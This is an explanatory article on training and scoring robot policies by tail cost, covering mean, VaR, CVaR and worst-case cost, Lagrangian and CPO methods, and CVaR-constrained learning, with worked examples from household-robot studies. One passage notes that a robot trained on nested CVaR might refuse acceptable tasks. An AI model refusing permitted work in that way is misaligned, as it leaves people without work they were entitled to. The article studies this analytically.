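# Risk-averse training of robot policies and evaluation by tail cost

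## What do mean, tail and worst-case cost measure?

A robot policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. To judge its safety, engineers run it many times, add up the safety violations in each run and summarize the results in one number. That number can be the average over all runs, the average over the worst few, or the total for the single worst run. Ordinary safety training adjusts a policy until its average is acceptable, while risk-averse training also requires its bad runs to be acceptable. The choice of number matters because a robot with a low average can still have a few terrible runs, and because developers often train on one of these numbers while evaluators publish another.

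### A household robot and its costs

Suppose an owner asks a robot to fetch a mug. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on tasks like this in simulated homes, where the robot drives through several rooms, finds an object and picks it up. The policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the images into features, a language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the motor commands.

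A rollout, or episode, is one run of the policy in one scene, from start to finish or timeout. A scene set is the finite collection of layouts, objects, starting states and instructions on which developers train or test a policy. Held-out scenes are test scenes that developers did not use to train policies or to choose between them.

The robot receives two signals. Reward measures progress on the task, and cost records safety violations. Zhang and colleagues watch for five hazards: getting stuck or bumping repeatedly in tight corners, hitting obstacles that have dropped out of view, damaging fragile things near the target, toppling precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation costs 1 at the step where it happens (for hazards that unfold over several steps, at the last of them). The episodic cost C is the sum over all hazard types k and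 time steps t:

C = Σₖ Σₜ cₖ(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and aₜ is the action.

Task success is a poor proxy for cost. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, checked recorded rollouts for mishaps such as slamming a bottle into a shelf or sweeping a salt shaker off the counter. Fifteen policies with over 90% success on tabletop tasks still broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of their rollouts. Counting violations also ignores their severity, as Fan and colleagues point out. With a contact limit of 200 newtons, a push of 201 newtons and a blow of 500 newtons each count as one violation. If each violation has a cost of 1, a robot that nudges a door thirty times scores far worse than one that shatters a vase once. Mean, tail and worst-case cost all have this problem because they are all computed from C.

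The standard way to keep the two signals apart is the constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. At each step the robot takes an action and receives a reward and a cost, and the next state depends, partly by chance, on the present state and the action. The policy should

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where E is the average over all the rollouts the policy could produce and d is the cost limit. Zhang and colleagues set d at 20% of the cost at which a comparison policy, trained for task success alone, had levelled off. Training formulas usually discount later costs a little, whereas C here is the plain sum.

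### Four numbers from twenty rollouts

Let policy A fetch the mug 20 times, with these costs in ascending order:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 12, 18

The **expected cost**, E[C], is the mean. The costs add up to 40, so the estimate is 40/20 = 2.

The **maximum cost** in this sample is 18. The policy's true maximum is the smallest number that C can never exceed, and the largest cost observed in a finite test may underestimate it.

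The other two measures need a tail fraction α, the share of worst rollouts to consider. With α = 0.1 that is the worst 10%, here two rollouts. (Many finance papers label the same tail by its confidence level, 0.9.) **Value at risk**, or VaR, is the cost that at most a fraction α of rollouts exceed:

VaR_α(C) = the smallest t for which P(C > t) ≤ α.

Two rollouts may cost more than the VaR, so VaR₀.₁ = 3. **Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of rollouts, here (12 + 18)/2 = 15. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) gives its other names as average value-at-risk, expected shortfall and expected tail loss. CVaR, VaR and the maximum are all tail metrics when used as evaluation scores.

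CVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and rises towards the maximum as α shrinks. In this list, it reaches the maximum at α = 0.05. CVaR is never below the VaR for the same α, so a policy with a CVaR under d has a cost above d in at most a fraction α of its rollouts, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) notes. A policy can also exceed d that rarely and still have a CVaR above d.

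If the worst cost rises from 18 to 38, the mean rises from 2 to 3 and the CVaR from 15 to 25, but the VaR stays at 3. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, argue that this insensitivity protects the estimate when the extreme values are unreliable but hides large risks when they are real. Hiding large risks seems the more serious problem for a robot that might break something or hurt someone.

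### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Textbooks often describe CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. This holds for continuous distributions but can fail for a finite list of costs. Three of policy A's rollouts cost 3 or more, and their average is 11, whereas the CVaR is 15. The tail may also contain a fractional number of rollouts. At α = 0.125, it contains the worst two and a half. Sarykalin and colleagues handle this by counting part of a scenario, which here gives (18 + 12 + ½ · 3)/2.5 = 12.6.

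Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, found a form in 2000 that avoids the sorting:

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊] / α },

where (x)₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to discrete distributions, including finite samples, and there the formula deals with split rollouts automatically. For n rollouts the expression becomes η + Σ(Cᵢ − η)₊/(αn). Policy A has αn = 2, and trying a few values of η gives:

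| η | Sum of the excesses over η | η + sum/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 27 | 15.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 15 |
| 12 | 6 | 15 |
| 15 | 3 | 16.5 |

Raising η by 1 adds 1 to the first term and lowers the second by half the number of rollouts still above η, because the excess of each falls by 1. The total therefore falls while more than two rollouts lie above η, stays level with exactly two, and rises with fewer. As η increases, the total first reaches its minimum at the VaR, and that minimum equals the CVaR, so one minimisation gives both. In training, η can be optimised alongside the policy's parameters.

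### When the ranking reverses

Policy B is clumsier and steadier. Six of its 20 rollouts cost 2, nine cost 3, four cost 4 and one costs 5.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | 3 | 4 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 15 | 4.5 |
| Maximum | 18 | 5 |

Policy A is safer than policy B by the mean and the VaR, but B is safer by the CVaR and the maximum. A has twelve rollouts with no collisions and two very bad ones, while B collides with something in every rollout. With a cost limit of d = 5, both policies satisfy a constraint on the mean, but only B satisfies one on the CVaR.

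The same reversal appears in experiments. In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) had a simple simulated robot steer to a goal past hazardous areas, with a cost of 1 for every step inside one and a limit of 15. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that ignored the cost, produced a mean cost of 21.7 and a CVaR of 56.5 at α = 0.1. They also trained SAC with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while it meets it. This lowered the mean to 14.3, within the limit, but raised the CVaR to 141.8. By these figures, the worst 10% of runs account for about 99% of the constrained policy's total cost, compared with 26% for plain SAC.

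Each row pools 300 test runs, 100 from each of three separately trained copies of the policy. A single badly trained copy could produce all the worst runs, which would then reflect unreliable training more than a policy that occasionally fails.

A score described with the word "worst" can still be a mean across rollouts rather than a tail metric. Fan and colleagues' Violation Severity Index, for example, takes the deepest violation within each rollout and then averages over rollouts.

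### Where the randomness comes from

C varies from one rollout to the next for three reasons. First, the scene changes. Zhang and colleagues draw the home, the robot's starting position and direction, the target object and the wording of the instruction. Obstacles also matter, especially because current policies do not consistently adapt their motion to the kind of obstacle, according to *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026). Second, the physics varies, so a mug may slip from the gripper in one attempt and not in the next. Third, a VLA policy defines a probability distribution over actions and samples from it. Some decoders pick action tokens at random, while others start from random noise and refine it into a movement.

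What the tail means depends on which of these the evaluator varies. Yang and colleagues used one environment with a fixed layout, where only the robot's starting state was random, and another that redrew the hazards and the goal for every episode. CVaR in the first environment describes bad luck within a single layout, while in the second it also covers unfavorable layouts.

Costs pooled across homes don't show whether high costs come from particular homes or from chance within each home. One policy might always incur a cost of 20 in one home out of ten and nothing in the other nine, while another has a 10% chance of a cost of 20 in every home. Both have a mean of 2 and a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.1. The difference matters to the owner of the home where the first policy always incurs the cost, and to a developer who wants to predict behaviour in ten new homes. Running each policy several times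 in each home would distinguish them.

### How many rollouts a tail estimate rests on

A CVaR estimate from n rollouts averages only about αn of them. At α = 0.1, the 300 rollouts of Yang and colleagues leave 30 to average. Fan and colleagues ran 20 rollouts of each tabletop task, or 200 for each suite of ten tasks, so a CVaR at the same α would average 20 rollouts for a suite and two for a single task.

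Each tail rollout consequently has 1/α times as much weight in the CVaR as in the mean, which is why the change from 18 to 38 moved one by 10 and the other by 1. Manistre and Hancock (2005), in *Variance of the CTE Estimator*, derived a large-sample formula for the resulting error. In the notation used here, the standard error is

√{ [V + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²] / (αn) },

where V is the variance of the costs inside the tail. For policy A, V = 9 and the CVaR lies 12 above the VaR, so the standard error is about 8.3 on an estimate of 15. The mean of 2 has a standard error of about 1. Relative to their size the two are about equally uncertain, because two rollouts supply 30 of the 40 units of cost and the mean depends on them as well. On 20 rollouts neither ranking of A and B is secure. With 300 rollouts from the same distributions the errors would shrink to roughly 2.1 and 0.26, and both gaps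 would be clear.

The CVaR estimate has a larger standard error than the mean, by a factor that depends on the shape of the distribution. For smooth distributions, *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026), a paper on investment systems, gives a factor of 1.17 at α = 1/2 and 2.47 at α = 1/20. The second figure is lower than the √20, about 4.5, that counting tail samples alone would suggest, because all n observations help to locate where the tail begins. This does not help with Policy A, which has many zeros and two disasters, and the factor there is about eight at α = 0.1.

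Guarantees that hold for any bounded distribution are much more demanding. For outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

√(3 log(2/δ)/(αn)) + 15 log(2/δ)/(αn).

The bound depends on α and n only through their product αn, the number of rollouts in the tail. With 30 tail rollouts and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds 1, the full range of the cost scale, so it guarantees nothing. A bound of 0.1 requires about 2,100 tail rollouts, or 21,000 rollouts in total at α = 0.1. Actual errors are usually far smaller than such bounds, but few robot tests include nearly that many rollouts.

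Heavy tails, in which extreme values are rare but enormous, make the problem worse. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that a single observation can then change a choice based on CVaR, even when the true values are well apart. A timeout caps a robot's cost, so their most extreme cases do not strictly apply. But the cap can be high. In Yang and colleagues' tests, episodes could last 1,000 steps, and the cost limit was 15.

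Some of the tail may also be missing from the data, and no formula applied to the recorded costs can make up for that. If a hazard occurs in 1% of rollouts, there is an 82% chance that it never appears in a test of 20 rollouts, and still a 5% chance that it never appears in a test of 300.

### Training on one number, scoring on another

*ShieldVLA* (2026) reports that safety training for VLA policies still relies mainly on penalties on expected cumulative cost. A developer who aims for a mean cost below 5 meets that target with policy A, but a buyer who computes the policy's CVaR gets 15. That score could be seen as unfair to a policy that was not trained to limit tail cost, or as what the buyer needs to know.

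The developer could respond by training on the CVaR itself. But a finite scene set has only a few worst scenes, and training will focus mostly on those. The score on that set may then improve more than the robot's safety in other homes does. The second question is therefore whether training on a tail score makes that score unreliable as a measure.

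## What does a limit on expected cost allow in the tail?

A limit on mean cost allows a few rollouts with very high costs, as with policy A. How high those costs can be depends on the limit and on how rare the rollouts are. Whether a trained policy produces such rollouts depends on how training enforces the limit.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The constrained MDP asks for the highest expected reward among policies with E[C] ≤ d. Neural networks learn by improving a single objective, so most methods put the constraint into it as a penalty:

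min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) },

where π is the policy, R its total reward and λ the Lagrange multiplier. With λ fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with λ points deducted for each unit of cost. The outer minimisation chooses λ. If a policy's mean cost exceeds d, raising λ lowers the expression without end, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the mean cost is below d, the expression is smallest at λ = 0 and the penalty disappears.

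In practice, training alternates between the two problems. It runs the current policy for a batch of rollouts, adjusts the network towards more reward and less λ-weighted cost, and then updates the multiplier with a step size β:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(mean cost of the batch − d)).

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. λ depends on the cost distribution only through the batch mean. Under a limit of 5, policy A would therefore lower λ despite its two disasters.

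The multiplier λ also reacts late. It accumulates past violations, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and the cost then keeps falling below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, dampened these swings by also making λ depend on the current violation and on how fast the cost is changing. Like the simple update, theirs controls only the mean cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two updates on eight simulated tasks. Neither was consistently better, and the ranking depended on the task and the cost limit.

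### A household robot with a cost limit

Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA with a multiplier. They started from a policy that had learned by imitation and refined it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. For each action they estimated a reward advantage Aʳ and a cost advantage Aᶜ, meaning how much more reward or cost the action leads to than the policy's average from the same situation. Apart from PPO's clipping, the update favours actions with a high value of

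(Aʳ − λAᶜ)/(1 + λ).

When λ is near zero, only reward matters, and when λ is very large, only cost does. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with the penalty.

The general formula has a separate multiplier for each kind of hazard, but the update rule adds the five hazards into one cost and uses one multiplier. The policy may therefore touch a lit stove more often if it bumps into fewer corners.

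The limit was 20% of the mean cost of FLaRe, the comparison policy. On the object-finding task, FLaRe's mean cost levelled off at about 11.6, so the limit was 2.32 violations per rollout. Zhang and colleagues chose a percentage to avoid an arbitrary absolute number, but the limit still reflects how unsafe FLaRe was rather than how much damage a household would tolerate.

The multiplier λ started at 0.001, with a step size of 0.035. Under the update formula, a batch with FLaRe's mean cost raises λ by about 0.32, whereas a batch with no violations lowers it by only 0.08. The mean cost usually fell below the limit within about one million of the 15 million training steps and stayed there, while λ took much longer to settle. Adapting λ also gave a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the same limit.

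*SafeDojo* (2026) keeps the multiplier but trains the policy inside a world model, a neural network that generates video of the predicted result of each proposed action. This lets the policy learn about collisions without the real robot hitting anything. For each starting scene, the policy produces 16 imagined rollouts, and a small network predicts the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a rollout is the mean of its 16 highest probabilities.

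This selects the worst moments within a rollout, not the worst rollouts, though it resembles a tail measure. The multiplier λ is adjusted by comparing the average over the 16 rollouts with a limit of 0.2. If the robot pressed against an obstacle for 16 steps in three rollouts and touched nothing in the other thirteen, the average would be 0.19 and λ would fall.

In simulated tests with obstacles near the target, the policy finished 53.25% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for Zhang and colleagues' method. The rates were nearly equal (49.62% and 49.50%) when the obstacles were farther away along the robot's path. The selected policy's mean predicted cost was 0.101, well under the limit, but *SafeDojo* cautions that this does not show that the policy meets the original constraint in deployment.

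### Constrained Policy Optimization

Lagrangian methods give no bound on violations during training, as Tangri and Calliess point out. This matters if the robot learns on real hardware. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proposed a method, CPO, that applies the limit at every update:

1. Run the current policy, and estimate its mean cost and its reward and cost advantages.
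2. Look for the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated mean cost is at most d and whose action probabilities stay close to the current ones. The second condition defines a "trust region", in which the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most δ. Outside it, data from the current policy would be a poor guide.
3. Solve this problem approximately, treating reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters. This step computes a new multiplier from scratch and does not carry over the old one.
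4. If no policy in the region meets the limit, take a step that only reduces cost.
5. Shorten the step until the estimates satisfy both conditions.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the policy after an exact update has a mean discounted cost of at most

d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the new policy's largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, over all states. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 1,400ε. That is too loose to reassure anyone with a real robot, and it leaves out errors in the estimates.

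The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the constrained cost almost directly to the limit in every task. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit eventually, but its cost spiked while a four-legged robot was learning to run. On that task, the results of using a fixed penalty were very sensitive to its weight. A weight of 1 led to massive costs, while with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn reward.

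CPO therefore controls the mean cost better during training, but still controls only the mean. A well-enforced limit can also become a target, since in the two simplest tasks the robots incurred almost exactly the cost allowed.

### Why training accepts rare, costly failures

Apart from a constant, the penalised objective is E[R − λC]. A 1% chance of a cost of 100 has the same penalty as a certain cost of 1, so making the cost steadier without lowering its mean does not improve the objective. Yang and colleagues note that training favours the policy with more reward when two policies are within the limit, even if its cost varies more.

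Suppose a robot can fetch the mug in three ways, and the limit on its mean cost is 2:

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Steady | 5.4 | 2 |
| Reckless | 10 | 20 |

Reckless behaviour alone would break the limit. A policy can stay within it by choosing reckless behaviour at random in 10% of rollouts and being careful in the rest, which gives a mean cost of 2 and a mean reward of 5.5. Steady behaviour has the same mean cost and a reward of 5.4, so the mixture is the best policy under the constraint, but the mixture's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20, compared with 2 for the steady policy.

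The steady behaviour doesn't score highest at any value of the multiplier λ. At λ = 0.25, careful and reckless both score 5 after the penalty, and steady scores 4.9. Reckless scores highest at any lower λ, and careful at any higher one. The preferred behaviour would therefore switch each time λ crosses 0.25, which is one way the oscillations arise.

A smaller example from Yang and colleagues shows how often a policy can exceed a cost limit that it meets on average. An episode has two steps. At each step the robot either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays where it is, for no reward and no cost. The limit on expected total cost is 1.95. If the robot moves with probability 0.9 at each step, its mean cost is 1.8, which is within the limit. But it moves twice in 0.9² = 81% of episodes, and each of those episodes exceeds the limit with a cost of 2.

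That policy leaves 0.15 of its budget unused, and more movement would earn more reward. If the robot moves with probability 0.975, the mean cost is exactly 1.95, and the cost is 2 in 95% of episodes. A robot that had to stay below 1.95 in every episode could move only once, for a reward of 1.

The example is less alarming than the 95% figure makes it seem, because no episode can cost more than 2, which is only 0.05 above the limit. The CVaR at α = 0.1 is also 2. A limit on the mean permits this pattern as well as that of the mug mixture, where only 10% of rollouts exceed the limit but their cost is ten times the limit.

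### What the limit does guarantee

Some protection remains, because C is never negative. The worst fraction α of rollouts contributes α · CVaR_α(C) to the mean, and the other rollouts contribute at least zero. Therefore

CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α.

Setting η = 0 in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives the same bound. CVaR is the formula's minimum over η, so it cannot exceed the value at η = 0, which is E[C]/α for non-negative costs. *Toward a Scalable Upper Bound for a CVaR-LQ Problem* (2021) uses this substitution in a control problem. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) expresses CVaR as the highest mean cost an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely. When costs are non-negative, this adversary can raise the mean by a factor of at most 1/α.

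A similar argument limits how often large costs occur. Rollouts that cost t or more contribute at least t · P(C ≥ t) to the mean, so

P(C ≥ t) ≤ E[C]/t,

which is Markov's inequality. The CVaR bound is close to the truth for some policies and far from it for others:

| Policy | Mean | Highest possible CVaR, α = 0.1 | Actual CVaR, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| Policy B | 3 | 30 | 4.5 |
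| Careful–reckless mixture | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| SAC, Yang and colleagues | 21.7 | 217 | 56.5 |
| SAC with a multiplier, Yang and colleagues | 14.3 | 143 | 141.8 |

The last policy has almost the worst tail that its mean allows, though a single badly trained copy could be responsible. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a mean cost of 2.32 limits the CVaR at α = 0.1 to 23.2 and the share of rollouts costing 10 or more to 23%. No rollout in their tests cost more than 10, so the tail was much lighter than the mean allowed.

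When the threshold t equals the limit d, Markov's inequality gives a bound of 1, so a limit on expected cost does not restrict how often a rollout's cost reaches that limit. In the two-step example, the probability of a cost of 2 is at most 1.95/2 = 97.5%. A robot would reach this bound exactly if it chose at random at the start to move twice, with probability 97.5%, or not to move at all.

The inequality is more useful at t = 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns costs so that the constraint, without discounting, limits the expected number of steps in unsafe states to δ. The probability of entering an unsafe state is then at most δ. The constraint is sufficient for this bound but not necessary. If a robot always spends 50 steps in the unsafe area once it enters, the constraint limits its probability of entering to δ/50, which is fifty times stricter than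 intended.

These guarantees apply to the true mean of whatever cost the developer limits. If training limits a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, a violation at step 300 counts as only 0.05, and the bound on the plain sum becomes much weaker. The bounds can also fail if good behaviour has a negative cost, because it could then offset a disaster in the mean.

### Turning a mean limit into a CVaR limit

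A developer who wants a CVaR of at most d can train with a mean limit of αd:

E[C] ≤ αd implies CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

This only requires a smaller limit on expected cost in the multiplier update or in CPO, not a new algorithm. For d = 5 and α = 0.1, the mean cost may be at most 0.5.

The smaller budget, αd, also excludes many policies that meet the CVaR limit, especially those with frequent small costs. Policy B has a CVaR of 4.5, within the limit of 5, but its mean of 3 is six times the budget. In the worst case, a policy that costs exactly 5 in every rollout meets the limit, but its mean is ten times the budget, a factor of 1/α. The two constraints are equivalent if all the cost falls in the worst 10% of rollouts, so the budget is about as strict as the CVaR limit when costs are rare and large.

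For the object-finding robot, guaranteeing a CVaR of 2.32 at α = 0.1 would require a mean limit of 0.232, or 2% of FLaRe's cost. At most 23% of rollouts could then contain any violation. The strictest limit Zhang and colleagues report was 10% of FLaRe's cost, and they found that it might already reduce task success slightly. Their main policy had a mean cost of 1.85 in testing, eight times the 0.232 limit. It is unclear whether a robot trained to that limit would still find many objects.

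*ShieldVLA* criticises Lagrangian training on expected cost because it often leaves residual violations or makes the robot overly conservative. A developer who relies on the mean alone can run into either problem, depending on the limit. The reward lost by tightening the limit varies with the task and with the limit being tightened. Spoor and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training policies at 25 fixed values of λ on each task. A stricter limit reduced reward only slightly where the curve of reward against cost was flat, but even a small reduction in cost lowered reward sharply where the curve was steep. The slope also changed between cost limits on the same task, so success at a limit of d says little about how useful the robot would be at a limit of αd.

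## How is a policy trained to limit CVaR?

A developer can avoid the overly strict mean limit of αd by constraining the CVaR itself:

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR_α(C) ≤ d.

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, solved this problem with a Lagrange multiplier. In place of the mean cost, they put the expression from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula into the penalty:

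min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π and η of { E[R] − λ(η + E[(C − η)₊]/α − d) }.

Training now adjusts the threshold η as well as the policy and λ. The expression is never lower than the true CVaR, so a policy that keeps the expression within the limit also keeps its true CVaR within the limit, even if η is badly chosen.

### One round of training

Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the current policy for N rollouts, and record the reward Rᵢ and cost Cᵢ of each.
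2. Move the threshold. If more than a fraction α of the rollouts cost η or more, raise η, and if fewer do, lower it. It settles at the VaR.
3. Give each rollout the score Rᵢ − (λ/α)(Cᵢ − η)₊, and change the network so that the actions in high-scoring rollouts become more likely.
4. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + β(η + mean excess/α − d)), where the excess of a rollout is (Cᵢ − η)₊.

Training uses the largest step size for the threshold η, a smaller one for the policy, and the smallest for λ. The threshold therefore nearly settles before the policy changes much, and the policy nearly settles before λ changes much.

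For the 20 rollouts of policy A, with α = 0.1, d = 5 and η = 3, the CVaR estimate is 15, so λ rises by 10β. Under a constraint on the mean, the same batch would have lowered λ by 3β. The two disasters exceed the threshold η by 9 and 15, so their scores fall by 90λ and 150λ, while the other 18 rollouts' scores are unchanged. A penalty on mean cost would lower the disasters' scores by only 12λ and 18λ, and would also lower the scores of six of the milder rollouts by up to 3λ.

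Step 3 relies on a formula for the gradient of the CVaR, which Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived as a conditional expectation. In the notation used here it is

∇CVaR_α(C) = E[ (C − VaR_α) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) | C ≥ VaR_α ].

Training makes the actions in each rollout whose cost exceeds the VaR less likely, in proportion to the excess. The VaR also changes with the policy, but the gradient formula needs no term for that because the VaR minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, so a small shift in it has no first-order effect on the CVaR. To estimate the gradient, a developer can sort a batch of N rollouts by cost, take the worst αN and use the batch's own VaR as the threshold. Tamar and colleagues optimise the CVaR itself, but note that standard penalty methods extend the estimator to constraints.

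Chow and colleagues prove that their updates converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change would improve. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a cap on episode length and at least one policy strictly within the limit. They tested the method on a stopping problem and online advertising, so their results don't show how well it works on robots.

### From policy gradients to legged robots

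*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) combines these updates with PPO, the algorithm behind SafeVLA, in a method called CPPO. The paper trains CPPO ten times on each of five simulated walking and swimming robots. Its mean reward was higher than PPO's on all five, although on most the gap was smaller than the spread between training runs. On the four-legged robot, CPPO scored 3,515, while an older CVaR method with simpler policy gradients scored 7.4. Simple policy gradients without a CVaR term scored only 12.8, so most of that difference comes from PPO and not from the treatment of risk.

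CPPO is weaker as a safety method than its name implies. It constrains the worst returns, not a separate safety cost, and it resets the limit each round based on the worst rollouts of the previous one, so a buyer could not specify a fixed d. Ying and colleagues also tested the policies with altered body mass and noisy sensors, but again reported average reward. They found that the average was more robust but did not measure the tail.

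In 2024, Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, extended the approach to spectral risk measures. These average all the quantiles of the cost, with weights σ(u) that never decrease towards the worst outcomes:

∫₀¹ F⁻¹(u) σ(u) du,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost at quantile u and the weights integrate to 1. For CVaR, σ is 0 up to the quantile 1 − α and 1/α beyond it. Other choices of σ keep rising within the tail. Kim and colleagues approximate σ by a staircase, which turns the penalty into a function with several thresholds and a steeper slope after each one.

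Gradient steps on the thresholds can get stuck at a poor local optimum. Kim and colleagues therefore keep a probability distribution over possible thresholds, train policies for thresholds drawn from it, and shift probability towards those whose policies earn the most reward within the limits. They prove that this finds the best policy when the problem is small enough to list every state in a table. Earlier methods guaranteed only a local optimum. In simulation, with α = 0.25, they trained two-legged and four-legged robots under limits on balance, body height and foot timing. They also trained simpler robots to navigate around obstacles. In every task, their method earned the highest reward among the methods that stayed within the limits.

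They also compared different weights by training policies for one navigation task under CVaR and under two measures that weight the most extreme costs more heavily, with settings that gave similar average costs. The CVaR policy had the widest gap between its median cost and its 99th percentile. CVaR weights everything inside the tail equally, so policy A would have the same CVaR of 15 if its two worst rollouts cost 4 and 26 instead of 12 and 18. A developer more worried about the single worst accident than a run of moderate ones has a reason to choose a steeper σ.

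### Why the robot needs to know its cost so far

Many training methods use a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future cost from a state and an action. For mean cost, the critic can learn from single steps through a Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[Q(s′, a′)].

The predicted cost is the cost of this step plus the predicted cost from the next state onwards. Past costs do not matter, because they add the same amount whatever the robot does next.

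Past costs affect which action is best when a policy is trained to limit CVaR. With η = 3, a robot that has caused no damage so far can bump a chair twice without changing (C − η)₊. If it has already reached a cost of 3, the same two bumps in the same state add 2 to this excess, and 20 to the penalised cost at α = 0.1. The best action therefore depends on the robot's history as well as its surroundings, and a Bellman equation in s and a alone cannot account for that history.

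The remedy is to add the remaining budget, y = η − cost so far, to the state. Each violation reduces y, and any total cost above η incurs a penalty of (λ/α)(−y)₊ at the end of the episode. Chow and colleagues show that an ordinary Bellman equation holds for the enlarged state (s, y) once η and λ are fixed. They build on a result by Bäuerle and Ott that, besides the current state, an optimal policy needs only the accumulated cost and the time step, not the whole history.

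*Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* (Kim and Min, 2026) gives an example in which the best policy uses this memory. An agent receives a random reward averaging 1, then has up to two choices between a risky option with a higher average payoff and a safe one that ends the episode. Because the example uses rewards rather than costs, the tail is the lowest 10% of totals. Always choosing the risky option gives a mean of 5.0 and a CVaR of 1.96, while the best policy for CVaR reaches 2.50. That policy takes the safe option at the first choice only if the opening reward was −0.2 or less, and at the second only if the running total is 1.1 or less.

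A VLA policy's usual inputs do not include a count of past violations, so a developer would have to add one. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot would have to detect its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues removed the count from their networks' inputs in their experiments to compare fairly with methods that do not use it, so the tested policies could not become more careful as violations accumulated.

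### Static and nested CVaR

The CVaR of the total cost of an episode is a static CVaR. A nested CVaR applies the measure at every step to the value of everything that follows:

V(s) = c(s, a) + CVaR_α(V(s′)).

Dynamic CVaR has a Bellman equation that needs no extra memory. It is also consistent over time, meaning that a plan that looks best at the start still looks best later. Static CVaR lacks this property if the robot recalculates it halfway through an episode, because the worst 10% of outcomes for the rest of the episode may not belong to the worst 10% of whole episodes.

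Static and nested CVaR can give very different numbers. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 10% chance of a cost of 10. At α = 0.1, the static CVaR is about 28. The nested CVaR is 100, because it takes the worst tenth of outcomes at every step, which amounts to ten bad steps in a row, an event with a probability of one in ten billion. A robot trained on the nested measure might refuse tasks that are acceptable under the static one. Tail scores computed from whole rollouts are static, so nested training optimizes a different quantity from the one being scored, even when α is the same.

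A third variant computes the CVaR separately for each starting state and then averages the results. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and Weng, 2021) defines its CVaR constraint this way. The earlier policy, which always incurs a cost of 20 in one home out of ten and nothing elsewhere, has a CVaR of 20 in that home and 0 in the other nine, so the average is 2, while the CVaR of all rollouts pooled is 20. Kim and colleagues attribute the results of one rival method, which earned the highest reward in the navigation tasks but broke the cost limit, to a similar average over states.

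### One policy for every level of caution

The remaining budget y can take any value in a wide range, so the enlarged problem takes a lot of computation to solve. An alternative method uses the adversary in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, which may make any outcome up to 1/α times as likely. Here the state includes the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at α. When the adversary makes a next state twice as likely, the risk level there doubles, because the adversary has used up part of its allowance. The method also seemed to give the best policy for every starting α in a single calculation, which would let a user adjust the robot's caution without retraining.

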